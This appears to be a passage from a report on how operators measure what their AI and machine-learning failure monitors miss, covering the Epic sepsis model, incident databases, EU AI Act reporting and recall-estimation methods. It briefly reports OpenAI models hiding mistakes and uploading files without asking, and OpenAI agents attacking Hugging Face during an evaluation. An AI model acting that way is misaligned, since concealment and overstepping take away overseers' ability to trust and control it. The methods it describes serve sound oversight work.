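Outside researchers found that the Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis by comparing its scores with what happened to patients. The model was already in wide use by then. Epic sells the patient-record software that many American hospitals use, and hospitals had adopted its sepsis warnings without much independent evidence that they worked.

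In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They used the hospital's records to decide which patients had developed sepsis, then checked whether the model had flagged those patients beforehand. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or about 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold the researchers chose, only 12% of alerts were correct.

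Doctors had often recognised sepsis without the model. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of all sepsis cases. This figure probably matters more than the AUC for a model meant to prompt earlier treatment.

Epic disputed the study's conclusions, but in 2022 it revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Hospitals already had the scores and diagnoses in their records, and any hospital with a few analysts could have made a similar comparison. The model may have performed this badly from the day it was installed, in which case a drift test would not have helped.

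### Which signal came first?

Each delay in the table runs from the start of the failure until the operator, or in Epic's case the outside researchers, established that it had happened.

| Case | Failure began | First sign | Established | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Testers' impressions before launch | 27 April 2025 | 3 days |
| Claude routing bug | 5 August 2025 | Users' complaints | By 4 September 2025 | Up to 30 days |
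| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI's search of old runs | By 12 August 2026 | Up to 55 days |
| Hugging Face attack | 11 July 2026 | Staff observations in May, then an alert on 27 June | 20 July 2026 | 9 days |
| Epic sepsis model | December 2018 or earlier | Outside researchers' study | June 2021 | At least 2.5 years |

Some failures seem to have been found faster than others partly because they were more common and visible. The GPT-4o update changed ordinary conversations for a huge number of people, and OpenAI recognised the problem over a weekend. The routing bug at first affected fewer than one request in 100 and took a month to find. Nobody using the Medicare portal would have noticed a problem. Doctors saw the false alarms from Epic's sepsis model, but a single hospital ward has too few sepsis cases for them to work out the model's recall from memory.

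The post-mortems cover only warnings that turned out to be right, so they don't show that operators should act on every complaint or every tester's unease. OpenAI does not report how often its testers felt that a model was slightly off when nothing was wrong, and Anthropic receives complaints all the time. Without counts of false alarms, nobody can calculate the precision of either signal. A sensible response to a vague warning is to label some outputs to check it. At OpenAI, that would have meant reading a few hundred replies before the launch to look for what was making the testers uneasy.

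The delays in the table may also be unrepresentative. The table includes only failures that someone found and described publicly, and the failures that take longest to find are the least likely to be among them.

### Incident databases

Incident databases collect cases from many operators, so a company can learn about failures its own users haven't encountered yet. A bank that runs a chatbot could use another bank's incident to write a probe or add a line to its grader's instructions. The databases are much less useful for estimating how often systems fail, because they don't record how many cases the systems handled without trouble.

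The AI Incident Database groups news reports and other accounts by incident. Its entry 1228, based on two reports, concerns a breach of data about applicants to a housing programme in New South Wales, after someone used ChatGPT without authorisation. The entry dates the incident to 12 March 2025, but the state authority did not disclose it until 6 October, almost seven months later. ChatGPT may have done what the person asked, in which case the incident would not count as a failure of the model in the sense used here.

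The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers and classifies news articles. It separates incidents, where harm occurred, from hazards, where it plausibly could. OECD's *OpenAI CEO Warns of ChatGPT Agent Data Disclosure Risks* (2025), an entry based on German news articles, covers a warning from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that people could trick the company's new agent into revealing private information. The monitor classed it as a hazard because the articles described no actual harm. Because entries come from news coverage, their number partly reflects how much journalists write about a product.

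Relying on news reports can badly distort comparisons between systems. Suppose a famous chatbot and a little-known hiring tool each cause 100 incidents a year, and reporters cover 20% of the chatbot's but 1% of the hiring tool's. A database built from that coverage would contain 20 incidents for the chatbot and one for the hiring tool. If reporters covered 5% of the hiring tool's incidents the following year, its recorded incidents would rise from one to five without any change in the tool.

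Voluntary disclosure also affects when cases become public. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had, among other things, hidden mistakes or uploaded files to public websites without asking. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the earliest dated from the previous October. Charting the incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden burst in September, even though they occurred over many months. Using the date of occurrence would fix this but undercount the most recent months, because some incidents from those months would not yet have been disclosed.

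### Reporting duties

Legal duties can make companies disclose failures they would prefer to keep quiet, but only failures they have found. Most of these duties cover only serious harm.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed adds deadlines, which Fortune gives as 15 days in general and two days for the gravest cases. OpenAI did report the German wiki to the Commission. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit either category.

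Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and some medical devices. A serious incident under the Act is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

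Providers must normally report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within ten days if someone has died, and within two days if it disrupts critical infrastructure. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate. Article 73 will therefore probably produce few reports before those dates.

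A reporting deadline that starts when an incident is discovered can shorten the delay in reporting it, but not the delay in discovering it. If a 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare case from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did, but OpenAI would have taken just as long to find the incident. With a sepsis model, the deadline wouldn't start until somebody recognised that a missed alert had contributed to a patient's death, and staff might never look for an alert that didn't appear.

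The threshold of serious harm excludes many failures an operator would want to know about. The Claude bugs probably would not have met it, and it is doubtful whether the GPT-4o update would have. Legal reports will therefore contain a much larger share of severe cases than live use does, and an analyst can't correct for this without knowing how many milder failures occurred.

OpenAI's voluntary procedure, announced with the six incidents, is broader in this respect. Any employee can flag a suspected case. Fried and Sabin report that the company intends to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which will generally involve other organisations, take longer, and the Medicare case would presumably have been one of them. OpenAI decides which cases qualify, although employees can appeal to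 senior leadership.

Mandatory reporting could discourage monitoring, because a company that searches its logs thoroughly will find more to report. Australia's planned rules may reduce this problem by giving companies that report promptly some protection from penalties. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the government has accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare case, including mandatory reporting within a fixed time. The government has not yet said how long companies will have to report.

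## How can operators tell what their monitors miss?

An operator can learn what a monitor misses only by looking for failures without relying on that monitor. Reading a sample of the alarms shows the monitor's precision, but its recall also depends on failures that raised no alarm.

The monitor in the running example flags 10,089 conversations a day, 90 of them failures. If staff read 2,000 of the flagged conversations, they should find about 18 failures, which lets them estimate the monitor's precision with a standard error of about a fifth of its value. The ten failures that the monitor misses are among the 989,911 conversations it doesn't flag. If an update changed the assistant's wording so that the monitor missed 60 failures instead of ten, the number of flags would fall from 10,089 to 10,039, and probably nobody would notice.

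Operators can estimate recall in four main ways. Each relies on a different assumption, so an operator learns more from using two or three than from perfecting one.

### Labelling unflagged cases

The most direct method is to label a random sample of the conversations that the monitor did not flag. Staff multiply the share of failures in the sample by the number of unflagged conversations to estimate how many failures the monitor missed. Then

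recall = caught ÷ (caught + missed).

This assumes only that the sample is random and that staff recognise a failure when they read one, but it takes a lot of labels. In the running example, staff who read 2,000 unflagged conversations a day would find a missed failure about once every 50 days. The rule of three gives a weaker result sooner. If staff read about 33,000 unflagged conversations, which would take 17 days, and found no failures, that would show that the monitor misses no more than 90 failures a day, so its recall is at least 50%. Showing a recall of at least 80% would take about 132,000 unflagged conversations without a failure, and staff would probably find a missed failure before reading that many.

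Weighted sampling can reduce the work, but the operator should not weight cases by the monitor's own score, because the failures that the monitor most confidently rates as sound would then be the least likely to be selected. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 publications and product pages, suggests prioritizing uncertain cases, high-risk decisions and cases on which two monitors disagree. It also recommends rechecking both flagged and unflagged cases when later evidence arrives, such as a delayed outcome or an expert's review.

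Even rare labelling errors can make a monitor's recall look much lower than it is. If staff mistake one failure-free conversation in 10,000 for a failure, they will add about 99 false misses a day to the estimate, and a recall of 90% will look like 45%. Apparent misses are few, so a second reader can easily check them all.

Failures that staff overlook can make the monitor's recall look higher than it is. If staff overlook the same share of failures in flagged and unflagged conversations, the errors cancel, but people are less likely to spot a failure where they don't expect one. Suppose a monitor flags 90 of 100 failures. If staff recognise 80% of the flagged failures and only 40% of the unflagged ones, they will count 72 caught and four missed, for an apparent recall of 95% instead of the true 90%. The operator can reduce this bias by mixing both kinds of conversation in one queue without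 telling staff which ones the monitor flagged.

### Planting known failures

Staff can plant failures and count how many the monitor catches, much as airports add fictional weapons to X-ray images. This checks the monitor, unlike a probe, which tests the assistant. For example, staff could copy a conversation in which the assistant correctly gave a refund deadline of 14 days, change the deadline to 30 days, and add the copy to the stream the monitor reads.

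Testing a monitor on planted failures takes far fewer cases than reading unflagged conversations. If the monitor catches all 29 planted failures, the operator can be 95% confident that its recall on such failures is above 90%, because a monitor with exactly 90% recall would catch all 29 less than 5% of the time.

The result applies to real failures only if the planted ones resemble them. Suppose 60 of the 100 daily failures state a wrong deadline outright, and the monitor catches 95% of these. The other 40 imply a wrong deadline over several messages, and the monitor catches 20%. Its true recall is 65%. If 90 of every 100 planted failures state the wrong deadline outright, the test will show a recall of about 88%. The operator can correct for this by measuring recall separately for each kind of failure and weighting the results by how common each kind is in live use. But the test can't measure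 recall for kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

Copies of real failures are more realistic than invented ones, but they are a biased sample because they include only failures that someone has already found, perhaps with the monitor the operator now wants to test.

It also matters where staff plant the failure, because a case inserted just before the monitor can't show whether the logging software drops or shortens such cases before they reach it. Naveed and colleagues propose making fault injection central to the evaluation of monitoring, by corrupting data, breaking document retrieval, causing wrong tool use and combining several faults at once. These tests show whether the monitoring software can identify the component where the trouble began, as well as whether it raises an alarm about the symptoms.

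### Replaying past incidents

In an incident replay, the operator runs a monitor over the stored logs from an earlier incident and records whether and when it would have raised an alarm. For example, Anthropic could run a monitor that counts Thai characters over its August 2025 logs to see how many days of stray characters in Claude's replies an alarm would have prevented.

For a fair test on past incidents, the monitor must use only the data that was available at the time, without labels that arrived later or corrections that engineers have since made. The operator should also replay some weeks without incidents to count false alarms, because a monitor that raises an alarm every day will catch every incident.

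Incidents used to tune the monitor can't also test it. An operator with 20 past incidents might set the thresholds on the 12 oldest and test on the eight most recent. Splitting by date is safer than splitting at random, since one bug can cause several incidents close together. If the monitor catches all 12 of the older incidents and six of the newer ones, the estimated recall is six out of eight, or 75%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 97%, so the test rules out a useless monitor but little else. If engineers then adjust the monitor to catch the two it missed, they will need new incidents to test it again.

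The replay's estimate is reliable only if future failures resemble recorded incidents. Since incidents are recorded only when somebody notices them, the estimate is probably too high for failures that are hard to notice. The operator should also leave out any incident that the same monitor originally discovered.

### Comparing two channels

The fourth method is capture-recapture, which compares the failures found through two separate channels. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains how biologists use it to count animals. They catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. They use the tagged share of the second group to estimate what share of the whole population they tagged. Software engineers have used the same method to estimate how many faults a large program contains.

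Suppose that over two days users report 40 failures, a classifier finds 60, and 12 are on both lists. The classifier found 12 of the users' 40, so its estimated recall is 30%. If 60 failures are 30% of the total, there were 200:

total = 40 × 60 ÷ 12 = 200.

The two lists contain 88 different failures between them, so about 112 escaped both channels.

With only 12 matches, this estimate is rough. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, give the Chapman formula, which reduces the bias in small samples:

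total = (40 + 1) × (60 + 1) ÷ (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 191.

The standard error is about 38, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 115 to 265.

Staff also have to match the lists correctly. If they overlook three of the 12 matches, the simple formula gives 267 failures and the classifier's recall appears to be 22.5%. They should confirm that every case is a real failure. If the classifier's list also contained 540 false alarms, the estimated total would rise to 2,000. Those false alarms wouldn't change the recall estimate of 12 out of 40, but false reports from users would lower it.

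Capture-recapture assumes that the two channels are independent, meaning that the classifier is equally likely to find a failure whether or not users report it. In practice, both channels often pick up the same conspicuous cases. The table shows 200 failures, with the channels independent within each row but not overall.

| Kind of failure | Number | Reported by users | Found by the classifier | On both lists |
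|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 50 | 30 | 40 | 24 |
| Subtle | 150 | 10 | 20 | 1.3 |
| All | 200 | 40 | 60 | 25.3 |

The lists are as long as before, but their overlap has doubled, so the formula now gives a total of about 95, less than half the true number. It gives a recall of 63% instead of 30%. If the operator could tell which failures are conspicuous, applying the formula to each row separately would give the right total. Otherwise, it is safer to treat the total as a minimum and the recall as a maximum.

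The estimate can also be too high. If the classifier blocks the replies it flags, users never see them and can't report them. The lists then have no overlap, and the simple formula divides by zero.

*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) notes that it can be hard to know whether two channels are even roughly independent. It solves this by using a random sample as one of them. Staff draw the sample after the other channel has closed, so that neither can influence the other. They must also be able to examine nearly everyone selected, and do so accurately.

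Doerfler and colleagues applied this design to 1,029 breast cancer patients in the Atlanta area. Hospital reports contained 64 confirmed cases in which the cancer had returned. Reviewers then read the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients and found 31 recurrences, 19 of which were missing from the reports. Of the 965 patients outside the group of 64, the random sample covered 188. The estimated total was therefore

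64 + 19 × 965/188 = 161.5.

The hospitals reported only about 40% of the recurrences. The 95% interval for the total was 130 to 204 recurrences, or a recall of 31% to 49%. Adding the hospital reports made the estimate more precise, since the random sample alone gave an interval of 113 to 206. The labels were imperfect, because reviewers of the random sample rejected three recurrences that an earlier check had confirmed.

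*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), an earlier analysis of the same registry, shows why staff should confirm cases first. The Chapman formula estimated 178.2 recurrences when applied to hospital reports, some of them false, compared with 159.5 from the random sample alone.

A random sample worked well in Atlanta because about one patient in six had a recurrence. In the running example, 2,000 random conversations would contain 0.2 failures on average, so there would usually be no failures to compare. An operator looking for a very rare failure will mostly have to rely on two imperfect channels and accept that both may miss the same failures.

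Capture-recapture can also estimate how many failures staff overlook. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes the method for two inspectors, which requires counting the defects found by each alone and by both. Suppose two people separately read the same flagged conversations. One finds 15 failures and the other finds 12, including 10 that both found. The estimated total is 18, so the first reader's recall is about 83% and the second's is about 67%. Both figures are probably too high, since two people are likely to overlook the same subtle failures.

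### Time to detection and false alarms

Recall counts a failure caught after a minute the same as one caught after a month. Time to detection distinguishes them by measuring the time from the start of a failure to the monitor's first alarm about it. An operator can shorten this time by lowering the alarm threshold, but that produces more false alarms, so time to detection means little without the number of false alarms per week.

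Suppose staff read 1,800 of the flagged conversations in the running example each day and find 16 failures on average. An update then raises the failure rate by half, so they find 24 on average. The operator wants an alarm when the daily count is unusually high.

| Alarm when staff find at least | False alarms per week before the update | Average time to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 21 failures | 0.9 | 1.3 days |
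| 26 failures | 0.09 | 2.7 days |
| 31 failures | 0.004 | 10 days |

The lowest threshold gives the operator nearly one false alarm a week. The highest gives one about every five years, but the update will typically cause about 500 extra failures before the alarm. The middle threshold looks best for most purposes, but an operator might prefer the lowest if a false alarm takes an hour to check and a failure loses a customer's savings.

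Average time to detection can hide missed failures. If a monitor catches three of ten incidents within an hour and never catches the other seven, its average time to detection is less than an hour. The share of all incidents detected within a fixed period is a better measure to report. For this monitor, it would be 30% within a day.

An early alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's monitor flagged suspicious activity about two weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, but staff let the evaluation continue. Operators should therefore record response time separately. Naveed and colleagues found that adding monitors or making them more sensitive often gives staff more to investigate without improving the response. The most common difficulty in their sources, mentioned in 31 of them, was working out which part of a system had caused a problem.

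### Forecasts frozen in advance

An operator can test its estimate of recall by using it to make a forecast. Before the test period, staff write down what they expect to find, how they will measure it and what result would prove them wrong, then leave all of it unchanged. OpenAI similarly froze its forecasts of GPT-5.4's failure rates.

Suppose an operator believes its monitor has 80% recall, and staff confirm that it catches about 80 failures a day. The operator can forecast that a weighted random sample of the whole log will give an estimate of about 100 failures a day. With the Neyman split described earlier, 30 days of labels would give a standard error of about 22. If the estimate is 200 failures a day, the forecast is wrong by more than four standard errors, and the monitor's recall is probably nearer 40%. Without a written forecast, staff could easily attribute the difference to an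 unusual month.

The forecast and the result need to come from different procedures, because if both rely on the same AI grader, both will miss any failures it can't detect.

### How many monitors have passed a live test?

Few published monitoring methods come with results from live use. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which present an approach or a tool.

| Evidence presented | Sources |
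|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 24 |
| Evaluation in live production | 9 |

Of the 45 sources without an evaluation, 42 are grey literature, meaning they appeared outside academic publishing. Most are the websites of companies selling monitoring tools. A company may have tested its tool privately, so these counts measure public evidence, not how well the tools work.

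The counts are also approximate. Naveed and colleagues looked at only the first 200 Google results and excluded methods with no evidence of real-world use, even if they had done well on benchmarks. For most sources, only one person extracted the data. Their reference list omits Pinterest's daily measurement of policy violations, so the count of nine is probably too low. Still, it would take many such omissions to change the overall pattern.

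Operators can't measure failure directly, so they measure proxy signals such as changes in the inputs, scores from an AI grader, response times and error codes. The review is critical of these signals, finding them better at revealing that something has changed than at showing whether the change does harm. Only two of its 94 sources monitor changes in the right answer (concept shift).

Naveed and colleagues recommend checking proxies against labelled samples and reporting how often they miss failures. If no labels or feedback are available, they suggest comparing several metrics. This is worth doing, but agreement between metrics is weak evidence because they can all miss the same failures, just as the lists used in capture-recapture can all miss the same cases. For example, an AI grader and a drift test may both miss a wrong refund deadline in a fluent reply.

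Some failures occur in parts of the system that a monitor doesn't cover. Naveed and colleagues divide an AI system into five layers: data preparation, the model, the steps an agent takes, the servers, and the application in which people use the results. No source in their review covers monitoring for all five layers, and only eight cover four.

The evidence is weakest for generative AI, which includes chatbots and agents. Of the 50 sources on it, 46 are grey literature and 33 are tool websites. On two of these sites, Coralogix claims more than 4,000 teams as users and Superwise says it has monitored over 10 billion model outputs, but neither figure measures the share of failures the product catches. The review also finds little evidence on whether AI graders stay reliable when the model, the subject or the conditions of use change.

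The nine live evaluations include tests of Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) and of Data Sentinel, a system for checking data. The strongest evaluation of monitoring for a large collection of models is probably LinkedIn's. According to *AlerTiger* (2023), the company had used its monitoring system, also called AlerTiger, on most of its production models for over a year. The system calculates statistics about each model's health, uses deep learning to look for unusual changes, filters the results and alerts staff. It found several problems, and fixing them led to significant gains in business measures. In a talk about the system, Xu (2023) describes how AlerTiger detected a shift in a model's inputs during a change to the user interface.

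Those gains are good evidence that some alerts were correct and worth acting on, which a test on stored data can't show. Naveed and colleagues class such business results as indirect evidence, because the results depend on the repair as well as the alert. The gains also don't measure recall, because a monitor that finds five costly problems will produce the same gains whether it missed none or 50.
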